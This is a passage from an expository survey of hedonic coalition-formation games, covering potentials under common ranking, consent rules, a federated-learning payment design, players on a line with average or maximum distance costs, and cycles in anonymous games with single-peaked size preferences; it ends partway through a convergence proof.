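Equal sharing made players 1 and 2 cycle, but it has a potential if groups can refuse entrants. When all members of a group get the same payoff, everyone ranks groups by the same list, which the literature calls the common ranking property. Caskurlu and Eser (2025), in *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, credit the first existence result to Joseph Farrell and Suzanne Scotchmer's *Partnerships* (1988). *Partnerships* proved that these games always have a core stable partition,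 in which no set of players could all do better by forming their own group.

Players can agree on how good each group is and still disagree about who should move where, because a player joining a group compares it with the group they left, while its existing members compare it with what it was before. *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, 2022) gives an example in which player 1 gets 1 alone, player 2 gets 3 alone, and each gets 2 together. This is run-and-chase again, and no partition is Nash stable.

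Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's potential is a list of all the players' payoffs, sorted from highest to lowest and compared entry by entry. In the example, the list is (3, 1) when the players are apart and (2, 2) when they are together. Player 2's leaving raises it and player 1's joining lowers it. But player 2 would refuse to let player 1 join, and the list rises with every move that the receiving group accepts. Suppose the mover's old payoff was 5. Everyone in the old group also got 5, so any losses among the players left behind start from 5. The members of the new group lose nothing, and the mover ends up above 5. The first entry to change therefore increases, to a value above 5, whatever the players left behind lose. Brandt and colleagues point out that moves that need the receiving group's consent always converge for this reason.

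A similar argument covers sets of players who leave together to form a group that all of them prefer. The partition with the highest list is therefore core stable and individually stable. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other partition makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Finding a Pareto optimal partition is NP-hard, even if groups have at most three members. If only core and individual stability are needed, a simple procedure of Suksompong's is enough. It forms the highest-ranked group, removes its members, and repeats with the remaining players. If several groups tie for the highest rank, the procedure must choose the largest, because otherwise it could leave out a player whom nobody would mind admitting.

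If leaving requires consent but joining does not, the list can be sorted from lowest to highest instead. When a player leaves a group that pays 5, the players left behind have consented, so they do not fall below 5. The members of the receiving group may lose, but they end up with the same payoff as the mover, which is above 5. Fewer players are therefore at 5 or below, none of them has dropped, and the list rises. In the two-player example, (1, 3) becomes (2, 2) when player 1 joins, and player 2 cannot go back without player 1's consent. Caskurlu and Eser used a different construction to prove that there is always a partition that is both stable in this sense and Pareto optimal.

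Sometimes no partition satisfies both consent rules. In an example from Caskurlu and Eser, players 1 and 2 each get 3 together and 2 alone. Player 3 gets 0 alone and 1 in the group of three, but lowers the other members' payoffs in any group they join. The only individually stable partition is {1,2}, {3}. If joining did not need consent, player 3 would join the other two, and nobody could object because player 3 would leave no one behind.

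### Total payoff when everyone must agree

If a move needs the consent of both groups, total payoff is a potential in every hedonic game, for the same reason that the sum of the players' positions in their rankings is. The payoffs can be any numbers consistent with each player's ranking.

However, players can block some moves that would raise the total. In the three-player example with values 3, 2 and −1, the partition {1}, {2,3} has a total payoff of 4. Player 1 would like to join the other two, which would raise the total to 8, but player 3 would lose 1 and refuses. Player 2 would like to leave player 3 and join player 1, but player 3 objects to that too, so the process stops at half of the highest possible total.

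Zech and Bullinger mention, as an alternative, allowing an improving move only if it raises total payoff. Total payoff is then a potential by definition, and one player's small loss cannot block a large gain for others. With symmetric additively separable preferences, this rule would rule out no improving moves, since they all raise total payoff.

### Payments chosen to create a potential

Someone who controls the payoffs can choose them so that a potential exists. Hasan's paper of July 2026 does this for federated learning, in which participants train a shared machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant trains the model on their own data and sends the updated version to a coordinator, who averages the models. When the participants' data differ a lot, one model may suit nobody well, and smaller groups may do better if each trains its own model.

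In Hasan's design, the coordinator assigns a value v_ij to each pair of participants. When i and j are in the same group, both receive v_ij (a negative value is a deduction) in addition to compensation for their costs. The participants' payoffs are therefore symmetric and additively separable, however complicated the effects of combining their data may be. The design rests on several assumptions:

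- The coordinator knows or can estimate what each group's model is worth, what it costs to run, and what each participant spends on taking part. Nothing in the design gives participants a reason to report their costs truthfully.
- The coordinator admits only participants who would not make a loss on their own.
- A group's results do not depend on how the other participants are grouped.
- In every possible group, the members' payoffs add up to no more than the group's surplus, meaning the model's value minus all costs. Since both members of a pair receive v_ij, twice the sum of the pair values must stay within the surplus.

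The last condition is demanding, because n participants can form 2^n − 1 groups, and estimating a group's surplus may require training a model for it. If no group makes a loss, the coordinator can satisfy the condition by setting every pair value to zero, but then the participants don't care which group they are in.

If groups must admit anyone who wants to join, every sequence of improving moves ends at a Nash stable partition. Hasan also considers groups that can refuse entrants, since a newcomer with unsuitable data can make the shared model worse. Any member j can block participant i, and does so exactly when v_ij is negative. The moves still allowed raise P, so every sequence of them ends at an individually stable partition.

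That partition may not be Nash stable, and P may be lower than it would have been without refusals. Suppose three players have the values 3, 2 and −1 from the earlier example and start alone. They end at {1,2}, {3} with P = 3, because player 1 will not admit player 3. Without refusals, player 3 would join and P would rise to 4. The outcome also depends on the starting partition. If the players start from {1,3}, {2}, player 2 can join the other two with their consent, and all three end up together.

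Once groups can refuse entrants, Hasan's payments are not needed for convergence either. If the coordinator divided each group's surplus equally, the participants would share a common ranking of groups, and Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's sorted list would rise with every accepted move. Unlike equal division, Hasan's payments also ensure convergence when groups cannot refuse entrants.

Neither version guarantees a high total surplus. P is half of what the participants receive, and the coordinator keeps the rest of the surplus, so raising P need not raise the total. In one of Hasan's examples, two participants have a surplus of 1/2 each when apart and a much larger one together, but the coordinator has set v_12 = −1. They stay apart, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. Hasan shows that the surplus of the partition with the highest P falls short of the maximum by at most the amount the coordinator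 would keep under the surplus-maximizing partition. But the participants may stop before they reach the highest P.

Hasan tested the design with four participants training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, using five random divisions of the data. Four participants can form only 15 groups and 15 partitions, so Hasan could check them all. In the main setting, the participants reached the partition with the highest estimated surplus all five times, in at most four moves. With equal sharing and no refusals, three of the five cases had no Nash stable partition, and every sequence of moves Hasan tried in them cycled. The test is small, and in three of the five cases the best partition left every participant alone. When Hasan reduced the value of accurate models to a fifth, two cases failed the admission condition, and in the other three the best stable partition had 4% to 23% less surplus than the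 best partition overall.

An earlier version, Hasan's *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning* (2021), used symmetric payments and a potential but assumed that merging two groups reduces the model's error. The 2026 paper drops this assumption, which is generally false when participants' data differ. In the main setting, putting all four participants in one group gave on average 26% less surplus than the best partition.

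Errors in estimating the pair values do not prevent convergence, because the coordinator pays both members of a pair the same amount even if that amount is wrong. They do affect which participants are admitted when groups can refuse them. Hasan compared two estimation methods against a more thorough benchmark. Training small groups five times and measuring their accuracy gave the right sign for 27 of 30 pairs. Comparing the directions of the participants' model updates gave the right sign for only 18, and all 12 errors made harmful partners look beneficial, so a group would have admitted them.

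## Players placed on a line, from 2002

Distance is symmetric, so if players wanted to minimize the sum of their distances to the other members of their group, the potential for symmetric additively separable preferences would apply, and every sequence of improving moves would end. But such players would avoid large groups even if everyone in them were similar to them. Ten companions at distance 1 would be worse than one at distance 9. Milchtaich and Winter (2002) have players use averages instead. Group size then has no effect of its own, but the old potential no longer works, because each arrival or departure changes the average for everyone else in the group.

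In the model, n players share m identical sites, and each tries to minimize a cost, which is 0 for a player who is alone. Milchtaich and Winter measure this cost either as the player's average distance to the others at the site or as the player's distance from the others' average position. A player at 5 with companions at 0 and 10 has a cost of 5 by the first measure and 0 by the second. The second measure suits groups that act as a unit, for example by setting a budget close to the average of what the members want, and groups in which outsiders judge each member by the typical one.

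### Five points in a plane

If people differ in two respects, such as age and income, a stable partition may not exist. Milchtaich and Winter's example has two sites and five players at the points (0, 0), (0, 47), (55, 62), (101, 55) and (74, −34), numbered 1 to 5 in that order. Each player's cost is their average distance to the others. None of the 15 ways to divide the players into two groups is stable, and five of them form a cycle:

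| Site 1 | Site 2 | Next move | Mover's average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 to site 1 | 72.2 → 69.9 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4 to site 1 | 93.0 → 87.6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 to site 2 | 81.6 → 81.4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 2 to site 2 | 79.2 → 78.4 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 | 5 to site 1 | 95.6 → 95.4 |

After the fifth move, the groups are the same as in the first row, but at opposite sites. Only one player wants to move in each row, so a different order of moves cannot end the cycle.

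Ahmadi, Awasthi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Individual Preference Stability for Clustering* that four points are enough for such an example. They studied the same condition as a way to sort data, calling a division stable if every data point is on average at least as close to its own group as to any other. They also proved that deciding whether a stable division exists is NP-hard, even for two groups, so probably no fast method works for every data set.

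The counterexamples depend on small differences. In the table, player 1 moves for a gain of 0.2 on a distance of 81.6. In one partition of the four-point example, a player moves because 0.71 is less than 0.715. Nearly stable divisions are much easier to find. Ahmadi and colleagues call a division t-approximately stable if no point's average distance to its own group is more than t times its average distance to another. For arbitrary distances, their method guaranteed only a t proportional to the number of points, unless it could leave some points out. *Constant Approximation for Individual Preference Stable Clustering* (2023) improved the guarantee to a constant t.

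Ahmadi and colleagues also tested standard sorting methods on 1,000 records of personal data, such as age and weekly working hours. With up to 100 groups, k-means++ left at most 90 records unstable, and t never exceeded 1.4. Random assignment to 100 groups left 990 records unstable, with a t of 11. Repeatedly moving an unstable record to its closest group mostly failed to make the grouping stable, because nearly every move made other records unstable.

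### Why a line is enough

When players differ in only one respect, each can be placed on a line, and a stable partition always exists. The proof uses partitions in which, if two players at different positions share a group, everyone at or between those positions belongs to it too. Milchtaich and Winter call these partitions segregating. Thomas Schelling had already given the argument for two groups in 1978.

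In a sorted partition, only the players at the ends of each group need checking for profitable moves. Let i be the highest player in a group and j a member a distance t below i. Everyone in the next group up is closer to i than to j by exactly t. Within their own group, i's average distance is lower than j's by at most t, because no member is closer to i than to j by more than t. So if j would gain by moving up, i would gain at least as much. The same holds for the lowest player and moves down. Nobody prefers a more distant group to the next one in the same direction.

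The proof begins with the m − 1 lowest players each alone at a site and everyone else together at the last site. Players then move in one direction only. Whenever the lowest player in a group would gain by joining the next group down, that player moves. At the start nobody wants to move up, since every player is either alone or already in the highest group. This remains true after each move down, for three reasons:

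- The mover is now the highest player in the group they joined, and has just found it better than the group above. Since the highest player does not want to move up, nobody else in that group does.
- The group they left has lost its lowest member, who was the furthest from its highest member. The highest member's average distance has fallen or stayed the same, and the group above has not changed.
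- The group they joined has gained a member at its upper end, so it is no more attractive than before to players further down.

The moves stop when nobody wants to move down. Since nobody wants to move up either, the partition is stable. If the groups are numbered from 1 at the bottom to m at the top, each move lowers the sum of all players' group numbers by 1. A player who is alone stays put, so no group empties, and one player from each group always accounts for 1 + 2 + … + m of the sum. The other n − m players each contribute m at the start and at least 1 at the end, so there are at most (m − 1)(n − m) moves.

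For example, let five players at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 8 share three sites, starting with {0}, {1}, {3, 7, 8}. The player at 3 has an average distance of 4.5 and joins the player at 1, at a distance of 2. The player at 1 then leaves to join the player at 0, who is only 1 away. The result, {0, 1}, {3}, {7, 8}, is stable. The player at 3 is now alone, which is the best possible outcome by this measure.

Ahmadi and colleagues found the same method independently. They also solved the case of two groups on a tree, where players stand at the junctions of a branching network without loops and measure distance along its branches. They conjectured that a stable partition exists on a tree for any number of groups.

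### Stable partitions that are not sorted

Under the average-distance measure, some stable partitions are not sorted. In the partition {0, 5, 5, 5}, {4, 4, 4, 9}, the players at 0 and 9 have an average distance of 5 from the rest of their group, and moving to the other group would raise it to 5.25. For the other six players, moving would raise the average from 1.67 to 1.75, so nobody moves. All eight would be better off if the players at 0 and 9 swapped groups, but no single player can make that swap.

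Milchtaich and Winter show that when a stable partition is sorted, no other division among the same sites makes everybody better off. If, in addition, no two groups consist entirely of people at the same position, no other division can make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

No unsorted partition is stable under the distance-from-average measure. In the example, the players at 5 are 1.67 from the average of their companions but only 0.25 from the average of the other group, so they would leave. In general, each player in a stable partition is on their own group's side of the midpoint between two groups' averages, so the groups are sorted. The stable partitions under this measure are exactly the sorted ones that are stable under average distance. The two measures agree on sorted partitions because only the players at the ends of groups need checking. An end player's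 companions are all on one side, so the player's average distance to them equals the distance to their average.

### A cycle of four players

Although a stable partition exists, improving moves can go round in circles. Let players 1 and 2 both stand at 0, player 3 at 0.1 and player 4 at 1, and let there be two sites. The costs in the table are distances from the average of the other members:

| Site 1 | Site 2 | Next move | Mover's cost |
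|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 to site 1 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 4 to site 1 | 1 → 0.95 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | 3 to site 2 | 0.4 → 0.1 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 4 to site 2 | 1 → 0.95 |

The fourth move restores the first row. Under average distance, the same moves are improving, and player 3's cost falls from 0.5 to 0.1 instead. This is another run-and-chase cycle, in which player 4 follows player 3, who is slightly closer than the players at 0, and player 3 leaves to get away from player 4. They are equally far from each other, but player 3 can join closer players and player 4 cannot.

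Since there are only two sites, every move is a best response. The game therefore has none of Monderer and Shapley's potentials and no best-response potential. The cycle exists whenever player 3 stands between 0 and 0.25.

But in every row a second player also wants to move. In the first row, player 2 could join player 1 and reduce player 2's cost from 0.55 to 0. Player 3 would then be left with only player 4, 0.9 away, and would follow player 2. The result is {1, 2, 3}, {4}, which is stable. In the second row, a move by player 2 to site 1 produces the same partition immediately. If the two players are equally likely to move first in each row, the chance of completing the cycle once is 1 in 16.

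### Moves in random order

Milchtaich and Winter prove that under the distance-from-average measure, for any number of groups, every partition can reach a stable one through some sequence of best responses, which makes the game weakly acyclic. If a player who can gain by moving always has at least some fixed positive chance of making their best response next, the process reaches a stable, sorted partition with probability 1 from any starting partition.

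The proof constructs a sequence of best responses that leads to a stable partition in two stages, the first of which sorts the players. With two groups, players want to switch if they are closer to the other group's average than to their own group's. First, the players in the lower group who are above the midpoint between the averages move up, starting with the highest, until none is left. Then the players in the upper group who are below the midpoint move down, again starting with the highest. After this the groups no longer overlap. With more groups, the construction separates the highest group first and then repeats the procedure for the rest.

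The second stage turns the sorted partition into a stable one. Players at the lower ends of groups move down until none of them wants to, and then players at the upper ends move up. As in the existence proof, the upward moves never make anyone want to move down.

Each stage takes at most 2(m − 1)(n − m) moves, so a stable partition can always be reached in at most 4(m − 1)(n − m) moves. For 100 people and five groups, the bound is 1,520 moves. It applies to a well-chosen sequence of moves, and players who move in random order may take far longer to reach a stable partition.

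### Self-effect, weights and crowding

A player who joins a group changes its average, so Milchtaich and Winter study a version with self-effect, in which players count themselves in the average. A player at 10 who joins one person at 0 moves the average to 5 and is 5 away from it. If the same player joins nine people at 0, the average is 1 and the distance is 9. Small groups are therefore more attractive, other things being equal.

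Every stable partition is still sorted, but the existence proof no longer works in general, because a member's influence on the group's average grows when another player leaves and shrinks when one joins. Milchtaich and Winter proved for two groups that a stable partition exists and that moves in random order reach one. They found neither a proof nor a counterexample for three or more.

Cycles occur here too. Suppose four players stand at −1, 0.1, 1 and 1, with one of the players at 1 alone and the other three together. The player at −1 joins the lone player, lowering their cost from 1.03 to 1. The player at 0.1 follows, lowering their cost from 0.45 to 0.07. The groups now look as they did at the start, except that the two players at 1 have swapped roles, so the same two moves can repeat. The process would end if, at the start, the player at 1 in the group of three joined the other player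 at 1.

If some members have more influence on the average than others, a stable partition may not exist even with two groups on a line. In Milchtaich and Winter's example, players at −2, 1/8, 1 and 5 have weights 3, 8, 2 and 1. Suppose the player at −2 starts alone and the other three are together. The player at 1/8 joins the player at −2 and moves the average so far that their distance from their group's average falls from 0.602 to 0.580. The player at 1 follows, and their distance falls from 1.33 to 1.23. This moves the average away from the player at −2, who joins the player at 5 and reduces their distance from 1.77 to 1.75. The player at 5 then joins the other two, reducing their distance from 5.25 to 4.27, and the player at −2 is alone again. The other three partitions into two groups are unstable too.

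People at the same position who move together have the same effect as one heavy player. Milchtaich and Winter replace the four players with crowds in the proportions 3, 8, 2 and 1. Six partitions are then stable against moves by one person. But if the crowds are large enough, each of the six contains a crowd whose members would all gain by moving together. The guarantee for the line therefore covers only people who move one at a time.

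Crowding can also prevent stability. Self-effect is equivalent to multiplying a player's distance from the others' average by 1 − 1/x, where x is the size of the group. This factor is 1/2 for a pair and 3/4 for a group of four. If players dislike crowds more strongly, so that this factor is squared, it is 1/4 for a pair and 9/16 for a group of four. Suppose players stand at −1, 0, 0, 0.05 and 1, with the player at −1 alone and the other four together. The player at 1 joins the player at −1, although all the others are closer, because a pair is less crowded, which lowers the player's cost from 0.553 to 0.5. The average of this pair is exactly 0, so a player at 0 joins them and has zero cost. The player at −1 then wants to leave. No partition of these five players into two groups is stable.

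### Maximum distance

The next big extension of the line model came from de la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line*. Their example is a set of runners training for a marathon, who want partners of similar pace but must share a limited number of coaches. They compare three costs:

- the average distance to the other members, as in 2002
- the maximum distance, which is the distance to the furthest member
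- the cutoff cost, which is the share of the other members who are further away than some threshold

Under maximum distance, every sequence of improving moves ends. The potential is the list of all players' costs, sorted from highest to lowest like the list of payoffs in games with a common ranking. It falls with every improving move. Suppose that a player's cost falls from 5 to 3. Nobody in the old group is worse off, because losing a member cannot increase anyone's distance to their furthest companion. In the new group, a member's cost rises only if the newcomer is now the furthest from them. That distance is at most 3, because the newcomer's furthest companion is 3 away. The list therefore loses a 5, and every cost that rises ends at 3 or less.

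In the game with players at 0, 0, 0.1 and 1, the list starts as (1, 1, 0.9, 0). When player 3 joins player 1, the list becomes (1, 1, 0.1, 0.1). Player 4 now has no reason to move, because the furthest member of either group is at 0, whereas under the other measures player 4 would follow player 3. Player 2 then joins players 1 and 3, which gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0), and the process ends.

This argument uses only the symmetry of distance, so it also holds when the players are not on a line, as with the five points in the plane, where no partition is stable under average distance. If players 1 and 2 start at one site and the rest start at the other, player 3 moves as before, but nobody then wants to follow.

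de la Haye and colleagues also consider runners who cannot bear to train alone, so that being alone has an infinite cost. A player who leaves a pair can then do enormous harm to the one left behind. To deal with this, they put the number of occupied sites at the front of the list and enter 0 for anyone alone. Nobody ever moves to an empty site, and a player who gives up being alone reduces the number of occupied sites. The list therefore still falls with every move. Existence is trivial in this version, because a single group of everyone is always stable.

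### Why average and cutoff costs cycle

Under average and cutoff costs, a player's departure can raise the costs of the players who remain. In the four-player cycle, player 3 leaves player 2 alone with player 4, and player 2's average distance rises from 0.55 to 1. This new cost is higher than player 3's old cost of 0.5, so the sorted list of costs rises.

De la Haye and colleagues constructed one cycle that works for both costs. It has 12 players, two sites and a cutoff threshold of 4. Players 4 apart therefore do not mind each other, but players 5 apart do. The table gives positions instead of players' numbers:

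| Site 1 | Site 2 | Next move | Cutoff cost | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 | 1, 5, 5, 8, 10, 14 | 5 to site 1 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 4.20 → 3.67 |
| 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 | 1, 5, 8, 10, 14 | 1 to site 1 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 8.25 → 7.14 |
| 1, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 | 5, 8, 10, 14 | 9 to site 2 | 0.29 → 0.25 | 4.00 → 2.75 |
| 1, 5, 5, 6, 7, 11, 14 | 5, 8, 9, 10, 14 | 7 to site 2 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 3.67 → 3.00 |
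| 1, 5, 5, 6, 11, 14 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 14 | 5 to site 2 | 0.40 → 0.33 | 4.00 → 3.83 |
| 1, 5, 6, 11, 14 | 5, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 14 | 1 to site 2 | 0.75 → 0.71 | 8.00 → 7.29 |
| 5, 6, 11, 14 | 1, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 14 | 9 to site 1 | 0.29 → 0.25 | 3.57 → 3.50 |
| 5, 6, 9, 11, 14 | 1, 5, 5, 7, 8, 10, 14 | 7 to site 1 | 0.33 → 0.20 | 3.50 → 3.20 |

Four players each move to the other site and back, while the other eight never move. The player at 1 follows the one at 5, and the players at 9 and 7 then leave. When the player at 9 leaves in the third row, the player at 7 loses a nearby companion and has their cutoff cost rise from 0.29 to 0.33, which is more than the previous cost of the player at 9. No player is ever alone, so the cycle exists whether or not players mind being alone.

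### Swaps

Cycles cannot occur if the only move allowed is for two players in different groups to swap sites when both gain. De la Haye and colleagues show that every sequence of such swaps ends under all three costs.

For average and cutoff costs, the potential is the total cost. In a group of s members, the total is 2/(s − 1) times the sum of the distances between all pairs or, for cutoff costs, the number of pairs further apart than the threshold. A swap leaves s unchanged in both groups, so the costs behave like symmetric additively separable preferences, and total cost falls by twice the two players' combined gain. For example, suppose the four players are grouped as {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and players 2 and 4 swap. Player 4's cost falls from 1 to 0.9 and player 2's from 0.1 to 0. The total falls from 2.2 to 1.8, which is twice the combined gain of 0.2. If a single player moves, s changes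 for both groups, and this argument fails.

Every sorted partition is stable against swaps, whatever the group sizes, so stability against swaps is a weak requirement. In the partition {0, 0}, {0.1, 1}, no two players want to trade places, but the player at 0.1 would join the players at 0 if their site had room for a third member.

### Monotone costs

The existence proof for the line does not depend on averages. De la Haye and colleagues identify three properties that it needs, and call a cost monotone if it has them:

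- If two players are on the same side of a group, joining it costs the closer one no more than the further one.
- If two groups lie one behind the other on the same side of a player, the closer group costs the player no more than the two combined, and the two combined cost no more than the further group.
- If any member of a group would gain by joining a group that lies entirely to one side, so would the member at that end.

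Because of the third property, only players at the ends need checking. The second property ensures that a move down never makes anyone want to move up. If being alone costs nothing, every monotone cost has a sorted stable partition, and one-directional moves reach it from the usual starting partition within mn moves. Average, maximum and cutoff costs are monotone.

A stable partition can still be a poor one. In {0, 0}, {0, 0}, {6, 6, 10, 10}, nobody can reduce their average distance by moving, and the total cost, the sum of these averages, is 10.7. The partition {0, 0, 0, 0}, {6, 6}, {10, 10} uses the same three sites and has a total cost of 0. The players at 0 occupy two sites when they need only one, but they have no reason to give one up. No finite ratio therefore limits how much worse a stable partition can be than the best one. With only two sites, and players who do not mind being alone,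 every stable partition has a total cost of 0 if any partition does.

The partition with the lowest total cost is not always stable. With two sites and players at 1, 1, 1, 4, 6, 8 and 8, the lowest-cost partition is {1, 1, 1}, {4, 6, 8, 8}, with a total average distance of 9.33. The player at 4 can reduce their cost from 3.33 to 3 by moving to the other group, which raises the total to 10. De la Haye and colleagues conjecture that under average distance, the partition with the lowest total is always sorted, but they have no proof even for two sites. Under maximum and cutoff costs, it is not always sorted. With players at 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and a threshold below 1, the partition with the lowest total cutoff cost is {2, 2, 2}, {1, 1, 3, 3}.

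Milchtaich and Winter left three questions open in 2002. With self-effect and three or more groups, they did not know whether a stable partition always exists or whether moves in random order converge. Under average distance, they showed a way to reach stability only from sorted partitions, and did not know whether moves in random order converge. The 2026 results of De la Haye and colleagues do not answer these questions, because they leave out self-effect and their bound for monotone costs applies to a single starting partition. The results also show how far the 2002 method extends, and that replacing the average with the maximum guarantees convergence from every start.

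## Preferences over group size, from 2002

In an anonymous hedonic game, each player cares only about how many members their group has. For example, a diner may want a table of four and not mind who the other three are. Players on a line, by contrast, care who else is in their group because that determines the distances. Anonymous preferences are shorter to write down, since with ten players, each ranks ten sizes instead of 512 groups.

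If the players agree on the value of every size, Rosenthal's sum is a potential and every sequence of improving moves ends. But players may disagree, as when one diner wants a table of two and another a table of eight. Single-peakedness is a weaker restriction that allows such disagreement. Each player has a favourite size and, on either side of it, never prefers a size further away to a nearer one. Sizes on opposite sides can compare either way, so a player whose favourite is 4 may prefer 6 to 3 or 3 to 6. The restriction is still strong, since only 512 of the 3,628,800 ways to rank ten sizes without ties are single-peaked.

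### Joining without consent

Single-peaked preferences do not guarantee a Nash stable partition. With two players, the only group sizes are 1 and 2, so every ranking of sizes is single-peaked. If A prefers size 2 and B prefers size 1, A keeps joining B and B keeps leaving, as in run-and-chase, although A now wants any companion rather than B in particular.

Adding a third player, C, who also wants a group of two would solve the problem, because A and C could pair up and leave B alone. Adding a fourth, D, who wants the same would bring it back. B leaves any group with other members, so B must be alone in a Nash stable partition. At most two of A, C and D can then be in a pair, and anyone who is not in a pair gains by joining B, so no partition of the four is Nash stable.

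If joining a group requires its members' consent, B rejects the newcomer, and the partition {A, C}, {B}, {D} is individually stable. D would like to join B, or perhaps the other two, but none of them wants a larger group.

### Joining with consent

Bogomolnaia and Jackson's *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002) proved that an individually stable partition exists in every anonymous game with single-peaked preferences. The proof starts with everyone alone and lets players move in a particular order until nobody can make another acceptable move. The resulting partition is also weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no other partition makes every player better off.

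Brandt and colleagues point out that players who start from a different partition may end up in a worse one. Suppose four players all rank the sizes 2, 3, 4, 1, from best to worst. If they start in one group of four, nobody moves, because the only alternative is to be alone. If they start alone, they form two pairs and then admit nobody else. Both partitions are individually stable, but all four players prefer the pairs.

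Without single-peakedness, an individually stable partition may not exist. Bogomolnaia and Jackson showed this with an example of 63 players, and later researchers repeatedly asked for a smaller one. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski, in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures in Hedonic Games* (2021), found one with 15. The cycle behind it is easier to follow in their game with seven players, the one in which players 1 and 2 return to where they began after six moves. The players rank the sizes as follows, with all sizes not listed coming last:

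| Players | Sizes, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 4, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Players 3 and 4 are a pair looking for a third member, and players 5, 6 and 7 are a trio looking for two more. Players 1 and 2 move between them:

| Partition | Next move | Size of the mover's group |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,7} | 2 joins {3,4} | 2 → 3 |
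| {1}, {2,3,4}, {5,6,7} | 1 joins {5,6,7} | 1 → 4 |
| {2,3,4}, {1,5,6,7} | 2 joins {1,5,6,7} | 3 → 5 |
| {3,4}, {1,2,5,6,7} | 1 joins {3,4} | 5 → 3 |
| {1,3,4}, {2,5,6,7} | 2 leaves to be alone | 4 → 1 |
| {2}, {1,3,4}, {5,6,7} | 1 joins 2 | 3 → 2 |

Every member of each receiving group gains from the newcomer. Every move is also a best response, even when the mover's options include groups that would reject it. In most of the cycles described so far, a second player also wanted to move and could end the cycle by doing so. Here, at each step, the move in the table is the only one that any player both wants and is permitted to make. Players who enter this cycle therefore cannot leave it, although the game has an individually stable partition.

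The players can enter the cycle from natural starting points. If everyone starts alone, they can form {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6,7} directly. If everyone starts in one group, players 1 to 4 can each leave and then pair up, which leads to the same partition.

### From seven players to fifteen

The 15-player example replaces the trio with eleven players, 5 to 15, and sizes 4 and 5 with sizes 12 and 13. Player 1 now ranks the sizes 2, 3, 13, 12, 1, and player 2 ranks them 13, 3, 2, 1, 12. Players 3 and 4 have the same preferences as before. Players 5 to 15 most want a group of 13, then 12, 15, 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 1. The corresponding six moves form a cycle.

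Enlarging the crowd from three players to eleven removes the stable partition. In the seven-player game, that partition is {1}, {3,5,6}, {2,4,7}, which splits up the crowd of players 5, 6 and 7. They would like a larger group, but players 2, 3 and 4 will not admit a fourth member. A crowd of eleven cannot be split up like this. In a stable partition, a crowd member who shares a group with any of players 1 to 4 is in a group of at most three, unless nearly the whole crowd is in that group. Each group of three has room for at most two crowd members, so the groups containing players 1 to 4 hold at most eight of the eleven. The remaining crowd members, of whom there are at least three, form a group, and everyone else in the crowd then gains by joining them, because they prefer a group of four to a group of three. The whole crowd must therefore be together in a stable partition.

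Players 3 and 4 must be together too, as Brandt and colleagues show by going through the places where players 1 and 2 could be. That leaves ten partitions, which differ only in where players 1 and 2 are. Six of them form the cycle, and the other four are unstable:

- If players 1 and 2 are both alone, they form a pair.
- If both are with players 3 and 4, player 3 leaves, because being alone is better than being in a group of four.
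- If player 1 is alone and player 2 is with the crowd, player 1 joins the crowd.
- If player 2 is alone and player 1 is with the crowd, player 2 joins the crowd.

Brandt and colleagues conjecture that 15 is the smallest number of players for which an individually stable partition can fail to exist. Their construction fails with a crowd of ten, because a stable partition then exists. Two members of the crowd join each of players 1 to 4, making four groups of three, and the remaining two form a pair. Nobody in a group of three gains by joining the pair, since that would be another group of three, and no group of three admits a fourth member. This does not rule out a different example with 14 players, and the conjecture is unproven.

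### Which order the sizes are in

Neither example has single-peaked preferences in the ordinary sense. In the seven-player game, player 2 likes groups of three and five but would rather be alone than in a group of four. Player 1 likes groups of two best but prefers groups of five to groups of four. Such preferences are plausible, since someone who plays tennis may prefer groups of two or four to groups of three.

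However, both games are single-peaked under a different ordering of the sizes. In the seven-player game, swapping 4 and 5 is enough, giving 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, 6, 7. In this order, player 2's favourite size, 5, has 3, 2 and 1 on one side, each worse than the one before, and 4 on the other. The other players' preferences also fit this order. The 15-player game needs the order 1, 2, 3, 13, 12, 15, 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 4.

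Brandt and colleagues therefore distinguish two conditions. Preferences are naturally single-peaked if they are single-peaked when sizes are ordered 1, 2, 3 and so on. They are generally single-peaked if they are single-peaked under some order of sizes that is the same for all players. The general version follows Duncan Black's 1948 work on voting, where options such as candidates have no order of their own. In papers on hedonic games, "single-peaked" usually means the natural version, but *ε-fractional Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2023) uses it for the general one. A theorem about "single-peaked" games may be false under the other reading.

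The two examples show that the general version guarantees neither a stable partition nor convergence. It allows a cycle even when no player is indifferent between any two sizes. The natural order matters because a group's size changes by one when someone joins or leaves, so a group that shrinks from five to three has to pass through four. An artificial order in which 3 and 5 are neighbours does not describe this, since no single move turns a group of three into a group of five.

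### Why moves always end

Brandt and colleagues prove that every sequence of moves ends if preferences are naturally single-peaked and joining a group requires consent. This holds from any starting partition, even if players are indifferent between some sizes. The proof assumes that a cycle exists and reaches a contradiction by finding a group in it that could never form again. It does not use a potential function.

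Among the groups that players leave during the supposed cycle, choose a smallest one. Let s be its size and L a player who leaves it. The proof shows that the s − 1 players left behind form a group that can never change again.

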